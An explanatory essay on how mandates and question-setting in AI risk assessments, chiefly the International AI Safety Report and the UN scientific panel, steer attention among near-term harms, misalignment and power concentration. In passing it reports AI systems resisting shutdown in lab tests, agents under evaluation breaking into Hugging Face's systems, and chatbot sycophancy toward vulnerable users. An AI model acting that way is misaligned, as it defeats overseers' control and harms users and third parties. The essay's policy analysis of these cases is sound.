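# How the questions chosen for AI assessments steer which risks get attention

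## AI assessments, agenda-setting research and three kinds of risk

Governments, international organisations and universities ask groups of experts to report on what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what harm it may cause. Ministers and diplomats use these reports when they write laws and prepare summits. Somebody decides which questions the experts will answer before they start work, and the questions vary a good deal between reports.

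Two reports from 2026 show how much the questions chosen for an assessment affect which risks it covers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, belongs to a series that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition addressed. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* in July. The UN General Assembly had asked the panel to consider opportunities, risks and impacts together, but had excluded military uses. The report covers data centres' water consumption, AI toys and machine translation into Tigrinya, as well as cyberattacks and loss of control.

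The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, had been senior advisers on the February report, which the panel cites repeatedly. Because the two groups share some members and evidence, the difference in their tasks is a plausible reason for the difference in contents. Most of the writers were also different, though, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task.

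### What an assessment is

An assessment here means a report in which appointed experts review existing evidence to inform decisions. A model evaluation is narrower. Researchers run tests on one AI system and record the results. For example, they might test a model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The experts who write an assessment don't run such tests. They read other people's evaluations, along with economic studies and incident records, and judge what the evidence shows overall for officials who won't read the sources themselves. The panel's *FAQ* describes the job as "synthesizing and analysing existing research".

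So an assessment depends on which tests other people chose to run. The UN panel complains that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and government experts mostly see the data developers decide to share.

A team of more than 30 people writes the *International AI Safety Report*, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The UN panel on AI has 40 members and must deliver a report every year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments. AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, is based at Stanford University, which accepted the computer scientist Eric Horvitz's proposal for it in 2014. A standing committee frames its questions, and a new panel answers the same questions every five years.

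The AI Index, also from Stanford, is a borderline case under the definition because its compilers mainly collect and chart data. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) has nine chapters, on topics from research and development to public opinion, and includes a count of reported AI incidents, which reached a record 362 in 2025.

### Three kinds of risk

Near-term harms are those that AI systems already cause or could cause soon, such as fraud, discrimination, sexual deepfakes and injury to users' mental health. Harm from chatbots is well documented. The UN panel reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and it cites studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. In several court cases, plaintiffs allege that a chatbot's failure to respond properly to suicidal thoughts led to a death.

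Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, which could lead to humans losing control. The panel's main example is of AI systems in laboratories that violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Researchers set up those situations deliberately, so the results establish that the behaviour can occur but provide little evidence of how often it would in ordinary use.

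The remaining kind of risk is power concentration, in which a few companies, states or individuals use AI to gain economic, political or military power that others cannot check. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China held 15%, and private firms produced 91% of notable models. That concentration becomes a risk of this kind when nobody outside can overrule the owners. The panel warns that concentrated capability could enable "authoritarian capture".

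These categories overlap because "near-term" describes when a harm arrives, misalignment describes how it comes about, and power concentration describes who ends up with power. One event can easily fit all three. The UN panel treats sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as an alignment risk in its chapter on security and as a danger to people in crisis in its chapter on individual flourishing and child safety. The panel also reports a study across 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. This distortion affects users today and gives an advantage to governments that already control the press. Where a handful of firms both build the most capable systems and design the tests for them, that concentration makes misalignment harder for outsiders to detect.

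Anyone counting how much attention assessments give to each kind of risk must therefore first decide how to classify sycophancy. Classifying it differently can change the totals even if the reports stay the same.

### The Chapel Hill study

Agenda setting is the process by which some issues, and not others, receive public or official attention. The idea that newspapers do this goes back at least to Walter Lippmann in 1922. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw made the first well-known attempt to measure it, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972).

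The researchers interviewed 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, between 18 September and 6 October 1968, during the presidential campaign. They reasoned that undecided voters would be the most open to campaign information. Each voter named the main things the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers also coded the political news that reached the town through local newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and two networks' evening broadcasts. They then correlated the emphasis each issue received in the news with the emphasis voters gave it. The correlation was +.967 for prominent news items and +.979 for minor ones.

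Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look. McCombs and Shaw calculated them across a handful of issue categories (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare, civil rights), so each rests on very few data points. They also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, without checking whether individual voters' priorities matched what they read.

A larger difficulty is that even a high correlation does not show who influenced whom. Editors may have led voters, editors may have known what worried their readers and covered those concerns more, or both groups may have been reacting to that year's events, including the Vietnam War and riots. McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations did not prove that the media set the agenda. Many studies imitated theirs, but a decade later opinion was still divided over which way the influence ran.

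Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, avoided the problem by editing the news. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to come to Yale on four consecutive days and watch what appeared to be the previous evening's network newscast. Participants completed questionnaires the day before the first viewing and the day after the last. The researchers had spliced in old stories and cut others, and they assigned the versions to groups at random. In the first experiment, 13 people watched a total of 18 minutes of reports on weaknesses in American defence over the week, while 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second among eight national problems for those who saw the reports, and its rank did not change in the control group.

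In a second experiment, with 44 people, pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw pollution stories, but inflation did not move. Iyengar and colleagues attributed the lack of change to participants having already rated inflation at 18.5 out of 20 at the start. If they are right, coverage has the most effect on issues that people do not already place near the top.

They also found an effect they named priming, in which viewers who saw heavy coverage of a problem gave the president's record on that problem more weight when judging his overall performance. The equivalent for AI would be an official who reads a report about loss of control and then judges a whole AI policy by how well it deals with that risk.

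Because the experimenters chose the stories, neither the viewers' earlier worries nor the week's events can explain the difference between groups. However, the groups were tiny, and the last questionnaire came only 24 hours after the last broadcast. The participants were also television viewers in New Haven, and applying the findings to governments requires separate evidence because ministers have staff, lobbyists and budgets to consider. Research on media agendas and research on policy agendas developed largely separately, and Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) tried to connect them in *A Failure to Communicate*.

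### Keeping issues off the table

Political scientists approached the same subject by studying power. In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider argued that every political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out."

*Two Faces of Power* (1962), by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, built on this in response to a debate about who ran American cities. Sociologists tended to find a small elite in charge. Political scientists such as Robert Dahl examined actual decisions, found that different people won different disputes, and concluded that many groups shared power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that Dahl's method could detect only the disputes that took place. They argued that power has another face, seen when someone sustains the values and procedures that "keep certain issues out of the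 public domain".

Bachrach and Baratz's best example comes from Dahl's own study of New Haven. A commission of prominent citizens there never vetoed anything the mayor proposed, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had little influence. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to. Their follow-up article, *Decisions and Nondecisions*, named this phenomenon "nondecision-making", meaning the confining of actual decisions to safe issues.

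The obvious objection to this idea is that no observation could count against it, because a veto and the absence of a veto would both prove power. Dahl had insisted on concrete cases for that reason. AI assessments are somewhat easier to study than city politics because some exclusions are documented, though not those of topics that nobody ever proposed. The General Assembly's resolution limits the UN panel to the non-military domain, and a footnote by Bengio and colleagues lists the topics dropped from their report after 2025.

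An exclusion also doesn't prove that anyone wanted to hide something. Bengio and colleagues openly explain their exclusions, saying that rigorous analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's broader one. Bachrach and Baratz wrote that people in a dominant position may be unaware of it simply because nobody has seriously challenged them.

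### Streams, images and frames

Agenda-setting research covers how issues get onto the agenda as well as how they are kept off it. John Kingdon studied how they get on in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). From 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government, mostly about health and transport, Kingdon concluded that three streams run largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as one the government should fix, often because a statistic worsens or an accident happens. In the policy stream, specialists develop and trade proposals, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and changes of personnel. Occasionally a window opens, and an advocate with a ready proposal joins the three streams.

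AI assessments belong mostly to Kingdon's problem stream. The AI Index's incident count is the kind of indicator he had in mind, and the UN panel describes itself as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which in effect commits it to staying out of the policy stream. But Kingdon found that elected politicians and their appointees did most to set the agenda, while academics and researchers had more influence over the alternatives that officials considered once a topic was already on it. This casts some doubt on the idea that expert reports steer attention.

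In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain why policy on a subject can stay the same for decades and then change suddenly. Their account relies on the policy image, which is how people understand and talk about an issue, and the venue, which is an institution with authority to decide on it. While everyone regards an issue as technical, a small community of specialists can handle it quietly in a single venue. If the image changes, as it did when Americans came to associate nuclear power with danger, outsiders take an interest, other venues claim jurisdiction, and the old arrangement may collapse.

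The chapter on this theory in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* traces the pattern to political institutions and to "boundedly rational decisionmaking", meaning that officials cannot attend to everything. Because attention is scarce, the choice of question is worth fighting over. The theory also gives a reason to look at who convenes an assessment, since a summit of governments, the General Assembly and a university committee are venues that admit different people.

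Communication researchers usually study what Baumgartner and Jones call an image as framing. In the standard definition, from Robert Entman's *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993), to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. Agenda-setting research has been moving in the same direction. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how researchers began by studying how prominent issues are and went on to study which of their attributes get noticed.

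If a sycophantic chatbot encourages a suicidal user, experts could accurately describe the conversation in three different ways. One could call the chatbot an unsafe product, blame a design that rewards engagement, and propose liability or mandatory safeguards. Another could treat it as misalignment, blame the training method, and ask for research. A third could point out that one company sets the behaviour of a system with hundreds of millions of users, and recommend using competition law.

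Writers on AI risk divide in roughly this way. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, with the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. They argue that each outlook narrows the options that seem reasonable. People who fear extinction push for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present harms regard reform as futile. Comparing one text per group is enough to show how the outlooks differ, but not whether they changed any government's decisions, which is harder to establish.

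### The chain to test

Put together, these theories suggest a chain by which the choice of question could steer attention to risks. Each link can fail separately.

1. Mandate. A convening body, meaning the government, international organisation or institute that commissions an assessment, settles what the experts must examine, for whom and within what limits.
2. Scope. During scoping, before anyone reviews evidence, the organisers fix the questions, limits and chapter outline, and some risks drop out.
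3. Wording. The phrasing and time horizon of a question change the answers experts give to it.
4. Evidence. Rules about what counts as evidence let the authors report some risks with confidence and leave them little to say about others.
5. Policy. Officials give more attention, money or law to the risks that the assessment covers.
6. Persistence. The early choice leads to lock-in: later funding, data, staff and rules build on it, and it becomes expensive to revise.

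The most serious rival explanation, which was also a problem for the Chapel Hill study, is that events or existing political interest may produce both the questions and the attention. The assessment would then reflect attention rather than cause it. This could be true of the February report. According to Bengio and colleagues, the governments at Bletchley Park had already declared in 2023 that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and a 2026 report on frontier risks could follow from that declaration.

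But the same declaration also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The 2025 edition shows that political interest left room for a broader report, so the narrower one was a choice.

The order of events is one way to tell the explanations apart. If newspapers and parliaments were already discussing a risk before anyone drafted the mandate, the mandate did not create that interest, though it may have prolonged it. Omitted topics can also help. If bias and privacy keep getting as much official attention as before, despite their absence from the *International AI Safety Report*, then the report's scope matters less than its critics think.

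Different questions may also produce much the same answers, and the two 2026 reports already supply some evidence against the chain. Although their tasks differ, both cover cyberattacks, loss of control, sexual deepfakes, manipulation and the labour market, and both warn policymakers of an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of harm may arrive too late to be useful. Scope visibly affected the coverage of bias, the environment and privacy, but it seems to have had little effect on the coverage of the dangers that already worried governments most.

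Experts can also emphasise different concerns under the same mandate. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) launched its report, Bengio spoke of deceptive AI behaviour and catastrophic harm, whereas Ressa complained that the forces driving AI forward are not those that will deliver its benefits. If emphasis depends more on the author than on the task, the choice of experts deserves the same scrutiny as the choice of question.

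Later in the process, officials may not read the reports, or may cite them to support decisions they had already made. A focusing event, a sudden and visible accident that draws attention to an issue, could also push a neglected risk to the top of the agenda within a week, even if assessment mandates had left it out. If neglected risks routinely and easily gain attention this way, there is no lock-in to explain.

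## Who commissions an assessment and who writes its questions

The bodies that commission assessments differ in how much of the question-writing they leave to experts. Governments agree on every chapter heading of a climate report before its authors start work. For AI100, a committee at Stanford settles the questions without asking any government. The table shows who can add or remove a topic in five assessments, and how much of that decision outsiders can see.

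| Assessment | Who can add a question | Who can remove one | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Governments, usually working from an outline that experts draft | Governments, by consensus | The approved outline and accounts of the session |
| IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity | Governments and biodiversity conventions by request, others by suggestion | Governments, when they choose among requests and approve the scope | The requests and the approved scope |
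| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair, within the topic the British government set | The chair | The procedures and the final scope, but not the discussion |
| AI100 | The standing committee | The standing committee | The questions themselves |
| UN panel on AI | The panel | The panel, though the General Assembly ruled out military uses | The resolution and its drafts, but not how the panel picked its topics |

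### Climate and biodiversity

The IPCC's members are 195 governments. When they decide to produce a report, governments and accredited observer organisations nominate experts for a scoping meeting, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists the governments elect, picks the participants. Those experts draft an outline, which gives each chapter a title and a short list of topics. Government delegates then debate the outline in a plenary and approve it by consensus. For the current round of reports, more than 200 experts drafted outlines in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, and the governments approved them in Hangzhou about three months later.

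The Bureau chooses authors only after this, again from nominations. The authors send their drafts to other experts and to governments for comment. Government representatives give final approval to the summary for policymakers, line by line, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The authors attend and can object if new wording contradicts the underlying chapters. The chapters don't go through line-by-line approval.

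A government that wants the IPCC to cover a topic can ask for it in plenary or nominate a specialist to the scoping meeting. To remove a topic, it has to persuade the other governments, although a delegation that refuses to join the consensus can hold out for a vaguer heading. The IPCC bars journalists from these sessions, but it publishes the outline, and a reporting service, the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, publishes accounts of who argued for what.

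The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has an extra step at the start, in which governments and the secretariats of biodiversity treaties submit formal requests for assessments, explaining why the subject is urgent and whether enough literature exists. UN agencies, scientific bodies and indigenous peoples' organisations can also send suggestions. A panel of experts and the platform's Bureau rank the requests and suggestions, and the plenary of governments decides which go forward to scoping. Experts then draft a scoping document with the objectives and chapter outline, which the plenary must approve before the assessment begins. A topic can fail at the ranking or at either plenary decision, but the list of requests is public, so outsiders can see which requested topics were not taken up. Bachrach and Baratz's critics wanted this kind of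 record, since it makes at least some non-decisions visible.

An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES assessment about three, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. If governments had approved the outline of an AI report in 2020 for publication in 2026, they would have fixed its chapters two years before ChatGPT was released.

### AI100

AI100 involves no governments. Its standing committee, led by the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, includes people from sociology, ethics and economics as well as computer science. According to AI100, the committee chooses the questions and recruits the panel that answers them, so one small group makes both of the choices that could steer a report. An outsider who wants a new question has to persuade a committee member. The published report includes the questions, but there is no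 public list of those the committee turned down.

The study is independent of governments but has a tie to industry, since Eric Horvitz was working at Microsoft when he proposed it. He traces it to a panel on the long-term future of AI that a professional association of AI researchers held in 2008 and 2009. The panel's questions were too big for a single study. The committee tends to return to the same standing questions, which makes its reports comparable but probably also makes new concerns harder to fit in.

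### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a report on the state of the science on risks from advanced AI. It chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. Pouget and colleagues write that Britain set up the procedures on its own and gave the chair full editorial control.

Other governments advise on the report through an Expert Advisory Panel. The UK government's notice on the report's procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), describes a panel with nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The nominees comment on the report as it develops and look for consensus. If they still disagree, the report can record their dissent. It did so in a note when Ireland's representative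 objected that the general tone of the May 2024 interim report was "excessively negative". An IPCC delegate with the same complaint could have held up the summary until the wording changed.

The British government set the overall scope by asking about advanced AI, and the chair decides what to include within it. The chair narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks. Bengio and colleagues explained this choice in print, but no public record shows which advisers supported it or whether any of the 30 countries wanted to keep bias and privacy in the report.

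The United States backed the first full report, in January 2025, but not the second. Bengio confirmed this to *Time* magazine in February 2026, saying that American officials had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The magazine could not establish whether they disliked the contents or were pulling back from international agreements generally. The report came out anyway because the chair doesn't need any government's approval. But most of the leading AI companies are American, and without US backing the report may have less influence on the one government that could regulate them directly.

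### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Every edition of the report has come out in time for a summit, and each summit's host has wanted to talk about something different.

Rishi Sunak's government called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit. It wanted other states, China included, to agree that the most capable models posed serious risks, and it wanted Britain to lead the work on them. In Seoul in May 2024, South Korea, which co-hosted with Britain, put innovation and inclusivity on the agenda alongside safety. The most concrete result there still concerned safety, as 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to publish plans for managing severe risks.

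France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, with safety included under trust. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to show that France was a good place to build AI, and announced €109 billion of investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. The British government complained that the declaration was vague on global governance and did not cover national security sufficiently.

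India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised it around people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. Others covered skills, social inclusion, science, economic development and access to computing power. These topics matched India's wish to speak for countries that use AI systems more than they build them.

The 2026 edition of the report, published about two weeks before the New Delhi summit, dropped several subjects that the hosts in Paris and New Delhi had moved towards. If the hosts' themes had determined the report's questions, it should have broadened instead. One possible explanation is that the 2023 mandate and the chair's free hand continued to shape the report after the political mood behind the mandate had changed. Bengio and colleagues gave a more ordinary reason, which is that the UN panel has a broader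 remit.

### How the UN panel got its freedom

Governments agreed in principle to create the UN panel when the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a text on technology, in September 2024. The compact left the details to negotiations, which Costa Rica and Spain ran during 2025. Successive public drafts from those negotiations show governments gradually giving up their ways of proposing questions.

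The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (February 2025) would have let the Global Dialogue on AI Governance suggest "potential areas of assessment" to the Scientific Panel on AI. In the first full draft, from March, 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General would define the research areas, and a separate committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly, would contribute to their work. This description comes from *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project that follows such negotiations.

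Outside organisations made different proposals for the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a smaller committee of technical experts, to combine rigour with political legitimacy. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, wanted to let governments and observer organisations nominate experts to working groups. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), from civil society groups, asked for safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance" and complained that the two-committee structure was unclear.

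The May draft gave governments their strongest position. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a new "Plenary on AI", a body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. The chairs of the Global Dialogue would also have passed on participants' suggestions. Three weeks later, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators had replaced the plenary with a yearly conversation with the General Assembly. They had also added language on independence and a requirement that the panel's summary report be non-prescriptive.

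According to Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, the bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could offer the panel administrative and governance guidance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text. Oweke was on one side of the dispute, but the drafts support this account where they cover the same points.

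The UN General Assembly adopted the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) by consensus on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325. The resolution lets the panel add thematic briefs to its yearly report "as it deems necessary", but no clause lets a government or group of governments set the panel a question. The panel's co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, and the Assembly may reconsider the whole arrangement at its 2027 session.

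Governments did gain some influence over who sits on the panel. The draft of 17 July, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), did not limit how many members could share a nationality or mention nominations by states. Under the final resolution, at most two members may share a nationality, and the Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The contrast between Bengio and Ressa suggested that an assessment's emphasis depends as much on who writes it as on the task they are given. If so, these late changes may matter more than the plenary would have.

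### Choosing the 40 members

An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. Secretary-General António Guterres then sent the General Assembly a list of 40 people, 19 women and 21 men.

The Assembly voted on the list as a whole in February 2026, with 117 states in favour, the United States and Paraguay against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member and could not vote on him separately. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that she also criticised "the nontransparent way" of choosing its members and said the United States would not cede authority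 over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

Other delegates told the panel what they hoped it would do, though it had no obligation to comply. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that China wanted capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI, to be a "core issue". Britain asked the members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

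Members of the UN panel came with their own priorities. Before the first report, Menna El-Assady, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, told Lennon and Mohamed in *Putting humans at the centre* that she favoured publicly owned digital infrastructure, models that reflect more languages and cultures, and watermarks to identify AI-generated content. The panel has 40 members from many disciplines, so someone has to choose among their priorities, and the resolution does not say how. Oweke points out that governments meeting in plenary write the rules of procedure for the IPCC and IPBES, whereas the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write their own while already producing reports.

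The panel states in its preliminary report that it "exercised full discretion" over the contents, but doesn't explain how its members used that discretion. This is the main complaint of Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argue that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and treats the harms of existing systems thinly, and that this emphasis resembles the research agendas of some of the panel's best-known members. They don't accuse anyone of bad faith, but they say that without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgement or is a side effect of the panel's membership. They are right about the missing method, but the "thin treatment" is open to dispute, since the report has whole chapters on human rights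 and on child safety.

Both sides could cite the panel's next choice of subject. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 21 September the panel had released a brief on the incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced it as the panel's first. No IPCC-style procedure could have added a question that fast. But the panel also chose misalignment, Bengio's own field, for its first brief over capacity-building and many other available subjects. Any panel would have found such a breach hard to ignore, so the choice is weak evidence of a chair's influence.

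Governments may still gain an indirect say in the panel's questions. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the chairs of the next Global Dialogue, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "priority areas" for AI governance. The Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. The panel could disregard those priorities, but it would risk having the Assembly change its terms at a review a few months later.

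### What companies and ministries want asked

Readers cannot tell from formal procedures who talked to the question-writers beforehand. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines the AI industry's influence on policy in the United States. It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The experts named agenda setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than any other. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, the capture of academic research in 10, the management of information in nine, and the media and the industry's social status in seven each.

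These figures count what experts believe, not how often companies succeed in changing an agenda, and people who agree to an interview about regulatory capture may be more inclined than most to see it. The sample is small, and it covers American policy rather than international assessments. Still, the experts mentioned agenda setting more than lobbying against bills, even though lobbying is much easier to observe.

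The UN panel's links to industry are partly on record. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the preliminary report. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on a technology fortune) but doesn't give amounts or conditions. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues say this lack of disclosure is not evidence of capture.

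Governments have preferences too, and a study of African policy suggests what some of them would ask for. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten African states and the African Union. They also read the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union, and coded each one for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and specificity about implementation.

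All 14 strategies scored high on development. Nigeria's strategy ties AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's to becoming a hub for the continent. Only Nigeria and Morocco scored high on safety, while six countries, including Egypt and Senegal, scored low. The risks discussed in the documents were mostly near-term harms such as disinformation, biased algorithms, privacy breaches and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to power concentration or to the risks of increasingly capable systems, which would include misalignment.

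The method has limits, several of which Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge. They scored the documents by reading them, because there were too few for statistical text analysis. They left out some material because of language, and official documents show what governments choose to present, not what they do. Kenya's strategy names "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems, which a different coder might well have counted as concerns about power concentration. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety while its leaders' speeches scored low, so a government's apparent priorities can depend on which documents are scored.

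Even so, the findings suggest why the fight over the Plenary on AI mattered. If African governments could have submitted requests, as they can at IPBES, they would probably have asked about farming, health care, skills and access to computing power, and then about disinformation. Few would have asked about misalignment. Iluobe and Selvan regard this omission as a mistake, since decisions about infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse. They also suggest that technology companies' influence on policy agendas is partly responsible, but they take that from other research and can't test it with their own documents.

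Keeping companies and ministries away from the questions altogether would be a poor solution, because they know things that a panel needs. Pouget and colleagues point out that companies own much of the latest data on what frontier systems can do and how people use them. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* relied on published sources and had no way to take in confidential ones. Ministries know which decisions are coming up and what their hospitals or schools could put into practice. Oweke argues that a panel completely isolated from governments can produce findings that policymakers have no use for.

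A panel can accept evidence from a company without letting it choose the question, much as a court hears witnesses who have an interest in the outcome. This separation is harder to maintain in AI, because outsiders won't know to ask about a model's strange behaviour if only the developer has seen it in an internal test. Pouget and colleagues also warn that commercial and legal interests could influence what companies choose to share. A public list of proposed questions, naming who proposed each one, would at least let readers judge for themselves, and IPBES already publishes something similar.

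## What scope limits and definitions leave out

Whoever writes an assessment's questions also decides what the experts will not examine. Readers can see some of these decisions in the table of contents, but few look for the ones made in a definition of AI or a sentence about the mandate.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government published in January 2025, had 13 subsections on particular risks. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues has eight. It keeps seven of the earlier subjects, adds human autonomy and drops six: bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. Those six filled about 38 of the 95 pages in the 2025 edition's risk chapter.

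The footnote that announces the narrower scope gives the first four of these subjects as examples. It doesn't mention market concentration or the research gap, the two dropped subjects that dealt most directly with who controls AI. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that the 2026 edition reviews "concentration of power", but no heading in the table of contents matches that description.

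### Where each report puts the three kinds of risk

The table below classifies risks by a rule that readers can apply using the three reports' tables of contents. A risk is listed as having its own chapter if a main division of the report is about it, a subsection if a smaller heading names it, and a passing mention if only the body text names it. It is listed as absent if the report never names it. Loss of control counts as misalignment, and market concentration as power concentration. In the UN report, the seven "domains" into which the panel sorts its findings count as chapters, and the eight shorter sections before them as subsections.

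| Report | Near-term harms | Misalignment | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Subsections, including fake content, bias and privacy | Subsection on loss of control | Subsection on market concentration |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Subsections, including criminal content and human autonomy | Subsection on loss of control | Passing mention, in India's foreword |
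| UN panel's preliminary report, 2026 | Own chapters, on human rights and on child safety | Passing mention | Subsection on the few actors that train frontier models |

The space a risk gets can differ from the weight the writers give it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives misalignment more weight than its headings suggest. No heading names it, but the panel's executive summary has four sentences on AI agents that break instructions and the lack of reliable ways to control them, and only two on concentrated power. The panel also chose loss of control as the subject of its first brief, in September 2026.

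Page counts can also mislead. In the 2025 edition, the environment took up 11 pages and loss of control took up ten, perhaps only because the writers had more studies of electricity and water to summarise. The UN report has 46 pages before its references, fewer than the 2026 safety report's risk chapter. It is also preliminary, and the United Nations expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

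### General-purpose AI only

Both editions of the safety report cover only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. According to the 2025 edition, this kind of AI had advanced fastest and researchers understood its risks least. The writers left out "narrow" AI, which developers train for one task or a few similar ones, though they acknowledged that it can lead to biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations.

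An assessment limited to general-purpose AI leaves out recommendation systems, which choose the posts and videos a person sees online, and facial recognition, which police can use to pick someone out of a crowd. Neither needs a general-purpose model, but both have affected far more people, and for longer, than AI agents have.

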